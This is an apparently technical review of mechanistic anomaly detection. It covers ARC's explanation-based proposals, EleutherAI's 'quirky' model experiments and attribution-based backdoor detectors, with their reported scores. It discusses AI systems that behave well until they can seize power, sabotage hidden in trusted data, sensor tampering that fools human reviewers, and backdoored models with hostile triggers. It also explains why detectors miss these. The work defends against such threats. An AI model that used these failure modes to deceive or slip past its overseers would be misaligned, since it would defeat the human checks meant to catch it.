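
An experimenter would use many examples of one mechanism as trusted data and check whether a detector flags examples of the other. ARC considers such pairs of mechanisms more natural than backdoors. These tests measure detection but don't show which mechanism is better, since a character may have good reason to be either scared or excited.

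Christiano gives a mathematical example in the discussion. A simple test for prime numbers checks whether

xⁿ and x leave the same remainder when divided by n

If n is prime, then n divides xⁿ − x for every whole number x. The same is true when n is one of the rare Carmichael numbers, such as 561, which equals 3 × 11 × 17. A test for this property can therefore give the same result for two very different reasons. A small change to the test distinguishes the two cases efficiently.

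At the time of the discussion, Christiano knew of no case where two mechanisms were clearly distinct but no efficient method could tell them apart. Even if an efficient method exists, it may be hard to find. For example, if someone scrambles a circuit that outputs 1 when either of two conditions holds, unscrambling it would reveal which condition caused the output, but working out how to unscramble it could be very difficult.

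Ramana Kumar, another commenter, suggested that a model's internal notion of a diamond might differ from ours, so the same internal explanation could apply to a new input even though the real diamond was gone. Christiano replied that the test flags an input if even one plausibly good sub-explanation fails. He asked for a concrete example of a model in which none would fail, and said he could not find one.

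Ramana Kumar also argued that the approach is unfalsifiable. A counterexample would need a model that knows the diamond is gone while its usual explanation still applies. If "knowing" means that the usual explanation no longer applies, no such model can exist. Christiano answered that researchers could look for models that carry out complex tampering plans that no explanation distinguishes from honest ones. This makes the central claim testable in principle, but a conclusive test would require an algorithm for finding explanations.

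### An AI that was always waiting

The ε rule might also miss an AI that behaves well only until it can seize power. Vikrant Varma pointed out in the discussion that deceptive reasoning could help cause the good behaviour in the trusted data, which would make that reasoning part of the normal explanation.

Christiano replied that such a model always decides to be honest on trusted data, as ARC's video-prediction model does. A sub-explanation can therefore replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain all the trusted behaviour. When the model later decides to lie, this sub-explanation fails and the test flags the output.

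Matolcsi shares Filan's worry that a broad description of the AI's normal reasons would include the betrayal, and adds that a narrow one would cause many false alarms in new situations. He doubts that a suitable boundary between normal and unusual reasons has to exist. Christiano's reply shows where one could be if the decision to be honest is a separate step that stays constant in the trusted data, but it doesn't show that real networks have such a step.

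Matolcsi also warns that the AI may already have committed small acts of subversion in the trusted data. This could defeat the test, because if a form of sabotage accounts for more than a share ε of the trusted behaviour, every plausibly good set must include it, and later sabotage of that form will pass the test.

### ARC's programme in 2026

ARC has also worked on a version of the problem that avoids deciding which reasons are normal. It assumes that developers have a slow model they trust and a faster one they don't. An anomaly is any case where the fast model's answer differs from what the slow model would give, and the detector has to find these cases without running the slow model. Matolcsi accepts that this settles the definition but doubts that it makes detection easier. He compares a fast neural network for chess with an exhaustive search through all possible games. The two may often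 choose the same move, but he cannot imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

In 2025, ARC turned to a more concrete goal. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, aim to estimate properties of a network's outputs from its structure more accurately than random testing can. They consider a catastrophe detector C that gives a model's output a score of 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. For a model M and inputs x from a distribution D, the quantity of interest is

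E over x from D of C(M(x))

Developers could train the model to reduce the probability of a catastrophic output, even if no catastrophe had ever appeared in testing. A June 2026 post from ARC, written as one researcher's view, describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights more efficiently than sampling does. The post lists five ingredients for aligning a powerful AI, including a mathematical definition of good behaviour and mechanistic anomaly detection, which it marks as optional. ARC's current plan therefore depends less on recognising unusual reasons, but it still needs a way to separate good outcomes from bad ones.

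Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. He writes in *Returning to ARC* that he still expects explanations to help developers train models based on what causes sensor readings, not just on the readings themselves. He says ARC has spent little time on this recently because the main bottleneck will probably be finding explanations at all. He thinks it very likely that good explanations exist for all computational phenomena, but that finding them is probably much harder than finding the phenomena themselves. He estimates a 10 per cent chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

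Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control superintelligence.

### Flagging everything new

A simpler alternative is to flag every mechanism that is absent from the trusted data and have people review it. Xu describes keeping a list of approved mechanisms, to which reviewers add any flagged mechanism they find harmless. If they find a mechanism harmful, they take the AI offline and retrain it.

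| Method | New defence | Tampering with both sensors | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε rule | Flag | Flag | A way to find explanations |
| ε rule with two sensors | Pass | Flag | The same, and sensors whose agreement depends on the diamond |
| Flag and review | Flag, then approve | Flag, then reject | Reviewers with enough time and evidence |

The review method does not require a theory of which new mechanisms are good. ARC thinks this may be acceptable for catching an AI that turns against its developers, because the developers can examine unusual situations as they arise. Until they have reviewed a new mechanism, the AI can keep using familiar ones, and ARC expects that it could still find solutions too complex for people to understand.

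The reviewers' workload depends on how fast the AI's environment changes. Xu expects false alarms to be rare if the trusted set is large and new inputs come from the same distribution, but that estimate no longer applies after a shift. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, and a change in its environment leads it to use a harmless new mechanism for 1 per cent of them. The detector would raise 10,000 alarms on the first day. One review would deal with them all if the detector could identify that they involved the same mechanism, but reviewers might have to examine thousands of cases if it treated small variations as different mechanisms.

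Reviewers also need evidence that the AI has not tampered with. Xu imagines tampering so thorough that a person with access to every sensor could not tell whether anyone else was still alive. A reviewer who relied on those sensors might approve the tampering and add it to the list, and the detector would then ignore it. ARC notes that even a correct alarm may not be enough if shutting down the AI would cause a catastrophe.

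Flagging and reviewing require a detector that can pick up a new mechanism, but not a full explanation of the model's behaviour. Researchers have begun testing simpler detectors on models with planted behaviours, as in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*.

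## Can activation-based detectors tell a new mechanism from new inputs?

A detector may flag an input because the model used a new mechanism or because the input itself was unfamiliar, so a good test has to vary both. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, ran such tests on language models that answer questions correctly for some characters and by a faulty rule for others. Some detectors separated the two kinds of answer almost perfectly. It is less clear how much they were responding to the rule rather than to the characters' names, and on one task they often rated the normal inputs as stranger than the others.

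### Two characters, two rules

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, wrote 12 sets of questions with two possible answers each and trained separate models on each set. When the prompt mentions Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. When it mentions Bob, the model learns to apply a faulty rule. Six of the tasks give an idea of the range:

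| Task | Question | Bob's rule | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Does this city have more than 30,000 people? | Is it in one of the ten most populous countries? | Small cities |
| Hemisphere | Is this city in the northern hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | Small cities |
| Addition | Is this sum correct? | Is it the true sum with the first digit raised by one? | Large numbers |
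| NLI | Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second sentence contain a word such as "not"? | Those that other language models get wrong |
| Sentiment | Is this review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | The same |
| SciQ | Is this answer to a science question correct? | Does the answer appear in the accompanying passage? | The same |

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. If the prompt claims that 24 + 35 = 69, the right answer is "false" because the sum is 59, but Bob's rule gives "true". If the prompt claims that 24 + 35 = 52, the correct rule and Bob's rule both give "false". Prompts like the second are useful because the output is the same and only the reason for it should differ.

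Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. The AUROC averaged up to 0.95, depending on the features. However, every prompt used to fit the detector contained the name "Alice" and none contained "Bob", so the detector could have succeeded just by detecting the new name.

### New names and harder questions

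In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (April 2025) replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. They then divided the data so that even the normal test inputs would be new to the detector:

| | Trusted set | Normal test inputs | Anomalous test inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names | Twelve Bob-like names |
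| Questions | Easiest quarter | Hardest quarter | Hardest quarter |
| Rule | Correct | Correct | Faulty |

The new names and harder questions in the normal test inputs are a covariate shift relative to the trusted set, but the models were trained on all the names and difficulty levels. The AUROC compares the two test groups, and both contain hard questions with names that are absent from the trusted set. A detector that responded only to difficulty would therefore score about 0.5.

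### Three ways to score an activation

Johnston and colleagues tried many detectors on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Three of them illustrate the main approaches:

- Mahalanobis distance, familiar from the tests on new classes, here measures how far an input's activations lie from the trusted average.
- Local outlier factor compares how densely the trusted examples surround an input with how densely they surround its nearest neighbours. It can cope with trusted data that form several separate clusters.
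- Quantum entropy also uses the unlabelled test inputs. It rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test inputs vary most. The score is a compromise between the Mahalanobis distance and the distance along that direction.

To see why the unlabelled test inputs can help, suppose the activations have two coordinates, the first depending on the rule and the second on difficulty. After rescaling, the trusted inputs form a round cloud around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. Alice's hard questions form a similar cloud around (0, 5), and Bob's form one around (4, 5).

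The Mahalanobis distance, which combines both coordinates, puts the centres of the two test groups 5 and 6.4 units from the trusted average and has an AUROC of about 0.84. But half the test inputs come from Bob, so the test data vary most along the first coordinate. A score based on that coordinate alone has an AUROC of 0.998, because it leaves out the difficulty that both groups share.

This advantage depends on anomalies being common. With half the inputs from Bob, the variance is 5 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. If only one input in a hundred came from Bob, the variance along the first coordinate would be 1.16, and a slightly wider spread of difficulty would make the detector separate inputs by difficulty instead. Johnston and colleagues call detectors that use test inputs "offline" and those that use only the trusted set "online". Only an online detector could catch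 an anomaly the first time it occurs.

### Near-perfect on arithmetic, mixed elsewhere

Quantum entropy had the best average AUROC, at 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. Among the online detectors, local outlier factor on activations averaged 0.846 and 0.762. The averages conceal large differences between tasks, as the scores for quantum entropy show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
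| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.000 each | 1.000 each |
| Squaring | – | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.538 |
| Hemisphere | 1.000 | 0.622 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.789 |
| NLI | 0.814 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.637 | 0.386 |

On the five tasks without arithmetic, the average is 0.89 for Mistral but only 0.58 for Llama.

Mistral's average was still 0.926 on questions where both rules give the same answer, compared with 0.964 where they disagree. The detector therefore found a difference inside the model between prompts that led to the same output, which is what mechanistic anomaly detection is supposed to do.

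### The rule or the name?

That difference may reflect the type of character rather than the rule. To choose a rule, the model has to work out whether the prompt names an Alice-like or a Bob-like character, and the trusted set contains only Alice-like characters. An activation that represents "Bob-like" would therefore look new even if the model never used it, like the yellow tint in the cow-and-camel model.

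Johnston and colleagues compared the fixed names with the larger set, using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. The new names lowered the score or left it unchanged on every task except modular addition, and on many tasks the drop was large. EleutherAI's earlier detector also got significantly worse. EleutherAI had expected it to be less affected because it used the outputs of probes, small classifiers that predict the model's answer from its activations, and a good probe should ignore the name.

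Detectors can also be tested on models that never learned the faulty rule. On some tasks, training had to stop before the model answered differently for the two kinds of name. A detector of new mechanisms should score about 0.5 on these models, because they have no faulty rule to find. Mistral failed to learn the rule for modular addition, yet quantum entropy separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The model may have begun to compute Bob's answer without using it much, but a difference in how it represented the names would explain the score equally well.

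Llama did not learn to answer differently on the hard questions in NLI, SciQ and Hemisphere, so the low scores on those tasks are mostly what a good detector should produce. They still count as failures in the mean of all ten Llama scores, which is 0.791 and would be 0.90 without those three tasks.

The detectors failed for Llama on Population even though the model had learned to answer differently for Bob. None reached an AUROC of 0.6 when Johnston and colleagues combined its scores over layers. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* concludes that a model can develop anomalous behaviour that matters in practice but that these methods do not reliably detect. The group then gave the work a lower priority.

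The update also identifies what the scores depend on. For each layer, it measures the separation between Alice's and Bob's hard questions as

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / (total variance of the activations)

where each μ is the average activation for one character. This quantity predicted the success of the Mahalanobis detector well. No detector in the 2025 paper did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But S was only weakly related to the same measure computed on the model's outputs, with an R² of 0.09, so differences in activations explained little of how differently the model answered. This fits a detector that responds to any large internal difference between the groups, whether or not the difference affects the answer.

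### Separate directions for rule and difficulty

EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations on the Population task along their principal components, the directions in which they vary most. At layer 16, the first component clearly separated Alice's prompts from Bob's, and the second largely separated the easy trusted questions from Alice's hard ones. EleutherAI suggests that the second component may track city size, which the task uses to define difficulty.

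This resembles the two-coordinate example. The network represents the change of character and the change of difficulty in different directions, so a detector could in principle respond to one and ignore the other. The experimenters could recognise the first direction because they knew which prompts named Bob. A defender who had only the trusted set would see that test inputs had moved in two new directions, but could not tell from the activations which one mattered.

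The structure was less clear on some tasks. On Sentiment, the layer-16 plots separated true answers from false ones, and partly separated questions on which the rules agree from those on which they disagree. They did not separate Alice from Bob, or trusted from test inputs. Quantum entropy still reached 0.975 on this task in Mistral, so the activations must have contained a difference that the plots did not show.

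### When the usual answer flips

Choosing easy questions for the trusted set and hard ones for the test also caused an unintended label shift. On Population, the easiest questions are about the largest cities, which all have more than 30,000 people, and the hardest are about the smallest, which all have fewer. So the correct answer was "true" for 100 per cent of Alice's easy questions and 0 per cent of her hard ones. On SciQ, it was "true" for over 99 per cent of the easy questions and "false" for over 99 per cent of the hard ones. The earlier bound on false alarms under label shift doesn't help with changes this large. It also assumes that each class looks the same after the shift, but harder questions look different.

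On SciQ, the flip can make the normal inputs look like the anomalies. Almost every trusted answer is "true". On hard questions, the correct answer is nearly always "false", so Bob answers "true" when his rule disagrees with it. A detector that responds to the answer will give Alice the higher anomaly score, because Bob's answers match the trusted set and her correct answers don't.

The scores fit this account. One online detector on Mistral had an AUROC of 0.587 on SciQ questions where the rules agree but only 0.079 where they disagree, so it ranked Alice as more anomalous in 92 per cent of pairs. Local outlier factor on activations fell from 0.520 to 0.296. Quantum entropy still scored 0.881 where the rules disagree, perhaps because it had access to the hard questions. SciQ was also the notable exception to the link between how well the two characters' activations were separated and how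 well detectors performed. The activations were often well separated, but the online detectors could not tell which group was normal.

Population has the same label flip, yet Mistral's online detectors averaged 0.909 on it, and several scored higher where the rules disagree. In Mistral, the difference between the characters was evidently large enough to outweigh the change in the usual answer. A flipped label is a serious confound, but detectors can sometimes work despite it.

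### What attribution patching added

Activations include everything the model represents, whether or not it affects the answer. To focus on what does affect it, EleutherAI also used attribution patching, the same kind of estimate that de Varda and colleagues used to locate arithmetic neurons. EleutherAI estimated how the gap between the scores for "Yes" and "No" would change if an attention head's activation were replaced with its average. The detectors then flag inputs on which these effects are unusual. This method compares the contributions of the model's components, whereas the influence-based method of Keenan and colleagues compares those of trusted examples.

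The benefit depended on the task:

| Model and task | Local outlier factor on activations | Local outlier factor on attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, average | 0.846 | 0.850 |
| Llama, average | 0.762 | 0.730 |
| Mistral, NLI | 0.513 | 0.957 |
| Mistral, Sentiment | 0.658 | 0.432 |

The NLI result shows that attributions can reveal a change that barely shows in activations. Across tasks and layers, attribution-based and activation-based scores had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 between two detectors that both used activations. Yet combining the two kinds of feature did no better than using activations alone. In EleutherAI's first set of results, Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.871 on Mistral's activations, 0.805 on attributions and 0.850 on both. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* reports that none of the attribution methods consistently beat simple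 detectors that use only activations.

A finer version of the method came closer to locating the switch between the rules. EleutherAI took identical prompts for Alice and Bob and estimated the effect of swapping the signal on each connection between two components. One connection, between the MLP blocks in layers 30 and 31, appeared to play a large role in switching between Alice's and Bob's behaviour on several tasks. This is better evidence about the mechanism than an unusual activation, but the method requires known examples of Bob's behaviour, which a defender would not have.

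### Shifted but normal

Alice's hard questions are the most useful part of these experiments because they are new to the detector, but the model answers them normally. However, an AUROC that compares them with Bob's hard questions does not show how many false alarms they would cause. In the two-coordinate example, a Mahalanobis threshold of 3 flags about 1 per cent of trusted inputs and 98 per cent of Alice's hard questions. A detector could flag all of Alice's hard questions and still have an AUROC of 1 if it scored all of Bob's higher. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to choose a threshold when the trusted set contains only easy questions, but they report only AUROCs.

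A better test would set the threshold on trusted inputs and report the false-alarm rate on Alice's hard questions separately. EleutherAI had already set aside all the groups that a fuller comparison needs:

| | Alice (normal rule) | Bob (faulty rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions, first four names | Ordinary inputs, used to set the threshold | Only the character and rule change |
| Hard questions, other names | Shifted but normal | Everything changes |

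Comparing Alice's two groups measures a detector's response to the shift alone, and a detector that did not respond to the shift would have an AUROC of 0.5. Comparing Alice with Bob on easy questions measures the response to the character and rule alone. The published scores come from comparing the two groups in the bottom row.

Experimenters should report results for the shifted normal inputs separately, because pooling them with unshifted ones can hide poor performance. If a tenth of the normal inputs are shifted, a detector with an AUROC of 1 against unshifted inputs and 0.2 against shifted ones has an overall AUROC of 0.92 (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2). The shifted group must also be large enough to reveal false alarms. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of raising no alarms on 300 inputs. A flipped answer can cause alarms by itself, so experimenters should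 either balance the answers or report the false-alarm rate for each answer.

Other fields have partial versions of this control. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the full-spectrum benchmark, which counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as normal. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a test for batches of deliberately manipulated images and note that harmless shifts may also trigger it, because it responds to any change in the properties it measures.

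### Checking that the computation matters

Even a detector that classified all four groups perfectly might be responding to the names, since Bob's prompts always contain Bob-like names. One way to check is to run the same prompts through the model as it was before it learned the faulty rules. If the detector still separates Alice from Bob, it must be responding to the text.

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) used a related control. Monitors were trained to predict whether a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output had changed a model's answer. Some monitors read the internal states from the original run. Others read the states from a rerun with a paraphrased prompt, a different chat format or an extra system prompt, but still had to predict what happened in the original run. On the task with user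 hints, monitors that read the original states had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, and those that read the reformatted conversation had 0.95 to 0.97. Across both tasks, the AUROC with the original states was at most 0.014 higher than with the best alternative.

These monitors learned from labelled examples, so the result does not transfer directly to anomaly detectors, but it does show that a monitor can predict behaviour well from activations without detecting the computation that produced that behaviour. The original run was notably more useful on examples where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, so these examples are a good test of whether a detector detects the mechanism.

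In *IDEA*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) try to remove the effect of unusual inputs from the detector's score. They study agents that operate a phone from screenshots and contain a backdoor activated by a visual trigger. A Mahalanobis detector caught a trigger icon in a fixed corner but missed one in random positions, because the randomly placed icon left the agent's internal state close to normal.

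Kou and colleagues therefore change the user's instruction and, separately, blur parts of the screen, measuring how far the agent's state moves each time. On a normal screen the instruction should control the action, while a trigger gives control to part of the image. But both interventions also have larger effects on unusual screens that contain no trigger. To correct for this, the method compares the effects on each screen with those expected for clean screens equally far from the average. It raises an alarm if part of the image has much more influence than expected, or if the instruction has much less.

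This method comes closer than a plain distance to testing whether the mechanism is unusual for that kind of input. It guarantees a false-alarm rate of at most 1 per cent, but only for clean screens that resemble those used to set the threshold, so a shift can still break the guarantee. Kou and colleagues use unfamiliar overlays and agents without a backdoor as controls. They also acknowledge a confound: their triggered screenshots came from recordings used in training, but their clean test screenshots did not.

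All these controls require someone to decide which shifted inputs are normal. In the quirky models, a hard question counts as normal because the model is supposed to answer it correctly, not because anyone has checked the computation. Sun found that a small language model's addition circuit changed with the number of digits, and the quirky addition task defines difficulty by the size of the numbers. Some alarms on Alice's hard sums could therefore be correct detections of a new but harmless mechanism.

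## Do detectors based on attribution separate mechanism from input better?

Attribution is meant to measure what a model uses rather than what its input contains. Explanation shift divides each output among the input features and checks whether that division changes on new data. Functional attribution perturbs the weights slightly and checks whether the model's error on a new input changes together with its error on trusted inputs. The first method can be unaffected by changes in a feature that the model doesn't use, and the second detects planted behaviour very well. There is much less evidence that these methods avoid false alarms under harmless shifts.

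### Dividing an output among the input features

Explanation shift usually relies on Shapley values, which come from a 1953 method for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the p input features. For a set of features T, let v(T) be the model's average output when those features take their values from input x, minus its average output overall. The Shapley value of feature j is

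S_j(x) = Σ over sets T without j of [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

This amounts to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the expected output changes when feature j is revealed. The values add up to f(x) − E[f], the same gap ARC wants to explain.

The cow-and-camel model answers "yes" (1) if the background is pasture or the picture has a sticker, and its average output in training is 0.5. For a desert picture with a sticker, revealing the background first lowers the expected output from 0.5 to 0, and the sticker then raises it to 1. Revealing the sticker first raises it from 0.5 to 1, and the background then changes nothing. Averaged over the two orders, the background contributes −0.25 and the sticker +0.75.

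| Picture | Background | Tint | Sticker | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasture | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pasture with a tint | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pasture with a sticker | +0.25 | 0 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Desert with a sticker | −0.25 | 0 | +0.75 | 1 |

The tint changes every stored state but none of these values, while the sticker gets credit only where it is present.

In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025) compare the distributions of attribution values on familiar and new data by training a second classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. An AUROC near 0.5 means the explanations have not shifted. If they have shifted, the second classifier's coefficients show which features are responsible.

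The detector compares populations of explanations, and these can shift without any change in the mechanism. For example, when cows fall from 50 to 10 per cent of the animals, the share of pictures whose background contributes +0.5 falls from 50 to 14 per cent. The detector would report a shift, even though the model still produces each answer from the background.

### Two linear examples

Mougan and colleagues give the example of a model f(x) = x₁ that ignores a second, independent feature x₂. The Shapley value of x₂ is always zero, so changing its mean or spread alters the inputs but not the explanations. In an experiment with a more complex, tree-based model, they added 1 to an irrelevant feature, and a statistical test found a difference in the inputs but none in the predictions or explanations.

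In another example, f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them rises from 0 to ρ. Testing each feature separately reveals nothing, because neither distribution has changed. The Shapley value of the first feature, however, changes from a·x₁ to

a·x₁ + (ρ/2)(b·x₁ − a·x₂)

Suppose a and b are both 1, the input is (1, 0), and ρ rises from 0 to 0.8. The two Shapley values change from 1 and 0 to 1.4 and −0.4, although the output is still 1 and the model calculates it in the same way. The values change because the features are now correlated, so knowing that x₁ is 1 raises the expected value of x₂ to 0.8. Half of that 0.8 is added to the first feature's Shapley value and the same amount is subtracted from the second's, because x₂ is actually 0.

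These are observational Shapley values, which fill in a missing feature with values that usually accompany the known ones. Interventional Shapley values, as in the table above, ignore these correlations, so the first feature's value would stay at a·x₁. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the application. The interventional version is better for questions about the internal mechanism because, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) explains, it gives credit only to features that the model uses.

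In the toy model's training data, the animal matches the background 95 per cent of the time. For a cow on pasture, observational values give 0.275 to the background and 0.225 to the animal, even though the model ignores the animal. For a camel on pasture, the values are 0.725 and −0.225. If backgrounds became random, observational explanations would therefore shift, while interventional ones would not. The shift would be a useful warning, since accuracy would fall to 50 per cent, but it would reflect a changed relationship in the data rather than a change in how the model answers. An earlier version of the work, by Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), used observational values in its experiments.

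### What explanation shift adds in practice

Explanations can reveal changes that don't show up in the predictions. Suppose a model adds two numbers, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the two ranges then swap. The totals keep the same distribution, but relative to the training averages, the first number's mean contribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1. The model still does the same addition, so here too the shift is in the size of the contributions.

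In tests where the predictions do change, explanation shift detection has only a small advantage over simpler monitors. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on a target that included the product of two features, then gradually increased the correlation between those features. Their explanation shift score had a correlation of 0.99 with the size of the change, compared with 0.97 for comparing the model's predictions and 0.01 for testing each input feature separately. On census data with a growing share of people from an ethnic group not seen in training, the explanation shift score had a correlation of 0.98 with that share, and testing each input feature separately gave 0.99.

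A better argument for the method is that its result depends on the model. On the same census task, decision trees only one or two levels deep showed no explanation shift, while more complex models did. A test on the inputs alone would give the same result for all of them. However, the detectors were weak at classifying individual explanations, with AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.63 across 42 combinations of model and detector on an income dataset. The experiments also cover only tabular data, and Mougan and colleagues leave images and language as an open question.

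Explanation shift, like any monitor without labels, cannot detect pure concept shift. Once new labels are available, Mougan and colleagues train a second model on them and compare the two models' explanations, which can show how the task has changed.

### Disturbing the weights

Functional attribution builds on influence functions, a tool from statistics for estimating how one training example affects a model's behaviour elsewhere. The classical formula for the influence of example z on a quantity φ is

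influence = −∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; w*)

Here w* is the trained weights, ℓ is the loss (the model's error on an example), ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. For large networks, H is too big to invert and often has no inverse. A newer version avoids H by sampling many slightly different sets of weights and measuring how the two quantities vary together.

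Keenan and colleagues adapt this version to detect anomalies. Starting from w*, they take a long series of small random steps. A pull towards low loss on trusted inputs and another towards the original weights keep the network close to where it began. At each step they record the loss on every trusted and test input. For test inputs, they measure the loss against ŷ, the label that the undisturbed model predicted. The basic score is

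score(x) = average over trusted z of Corr_w( ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w) )

A low score means that no group of trusted inputs accounts well for the model's behaviour on x. For example, four disturbed copies of a network might give these losses, all measured against the label "airplane":

| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – |
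| New aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Cat with a checkerboard trigger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

Copies 2 and 4 have presumably damaged something that recognises aeroplanes, and copies 3 and 4 something that recognises the checkerboard.

The researchers also tried a class-based variant of the score, which averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since a normal aeroplane need only resemble other aeroplanes. Another variant, a concordance score, also penalises differences in the size of the losses. An offline version also compares all the test inputs with each other, which helps when many of them share the same anomaly.

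### Sharp and flat directions

For small disturbances, the covariance between two losses is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ (βH_T + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(x)

where H_T is the Hessian for the trusted data and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls. A direction in weight space is sharp if moving along it quickly raises the trusted loss, and flat if it hardly matters. The network's normal abilities depend mostly on sharp directions. A planted behaviour that leaves normal accuracy intact has to depend mostly on flat ones. If the gradients for normal and triggered inputs lie entirely in different directions, this product is zero and their losses do not vary together.

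The separation is only partial. Keenan and colleagues tested it on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to calculate the full Hessian. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90 per cent of the squared gradient for normal images, whereas triggered images needed 1,605 directions to reach the same share. In their theory, detection should succeed when R²·A > 1, where R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with normal ones than with triggered ones, and A measures how much more the triggered gradients lie in flat directions. For this network, R²·A was 1.15, just above the threshold. They acknowledge that the approximation is not strictly valid for real networks and offer it as geometric intuition.

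Nothing in this argument restricts low correlations to harmful mechanisms. Suppose the toy model gives "yes" the score

w_b·b + w_t·t + w_c·c

where b, t and c stand for pasture, sticker and tint, and the trained value of w_c is zero. In a disturbed copy, w_c is no longer exactly zero, so the tint begins to affect the loss. For small, independent disturbances, the loss on an ordinary pasture picture follows w_b, while the loss on a tinted one follows w_b + w_c. If both weights vary equally, the correlation between these losses is 0.71. But no trusted picture has a tint, so the trusted data hold w_b in place without restraining w_c. If w_b has a tenth of the variance of w_c, the correlation falls to 0.30.

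A desert picture with a sticker depends only on w_t, so its correlation with the trusted pasture picture is zero and it still ranks as the most unusual. But a pasture picture with a sticker has the same correlation as a tinted one. Interventional Shapley values can distinguish these two pictures because they do not change the weights. Only experiments can settle whether unused links cause many false alarms in a large network.

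### Planted behaviour

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers on 25 combinations of backdoor attack and dataset, with triggers in 5 per cent of the training images. They used the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(fall in the attack's success rate − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that cuts an attack's success from 100 to 4 per cent but lowers normal accuracy by 10 points scores 0.93, while a useless defence scores 0.5. The concordance version averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing method, and the offline version reached 0.97. With triggers in only 0.1 per cent of the training images, the best online score was 0.63 and the best existing method scored 0.59. The detectors used the alarm thresholds that gave the highest scores, which a defender without examples of the attack could not choose in advance.

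In language models, the AUROC was at least 0.98 in every test. The models gave a fixed hostile reply when a prompt contained a certain tag or, in a harder version, when a short biography showed that the user was a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Mahalanobis distance | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 1,024 | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
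| Gemma 2 2B, tag | 4,096 | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Gemma 2 2B, biography | 16,384 | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

The method also worked on a model trained to evade activation-based detectors.

The image results are better evidence about mechanisms than the language results, because a triggered image and a trusted one can receive the same label. In the language tests, every triggered prompt produced the same hostile sentence, while the normal prompts produced ordinary replies. The score depends on the model's loss on its own reply, so an unusual reply alone might lower the correlation.

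A test on EleutherAI's quirky arithmetic models removes that difference, since both Alice and Bob answer only "True" or "False". The offline version separated them with an AUROC of 1.0. In a plot of the correlations, the prompts grouped first by answer and then by character. But the trusted set contained only Alice, so the perfect score could again reflect the new name as well as the new rule. Keenan and colleagues also left out the change from easy to hard questions, which would have shown how the method treats new inputs that the model handles normally.

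### New classes, altered images and noise

To test functional attribution on new classes, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss on the predicted label with a measure of how much the whole set of class probabilities changed. The AUROCs were competitive with those of standard detectors:

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution, online | 0.865 | 0.904 | 0.797 | 0.811 |
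| Functional attribution, offline | 0.852 | 0.939 | 0.769 | 0.862 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.802 | 0.824 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.803 | 0.778 |

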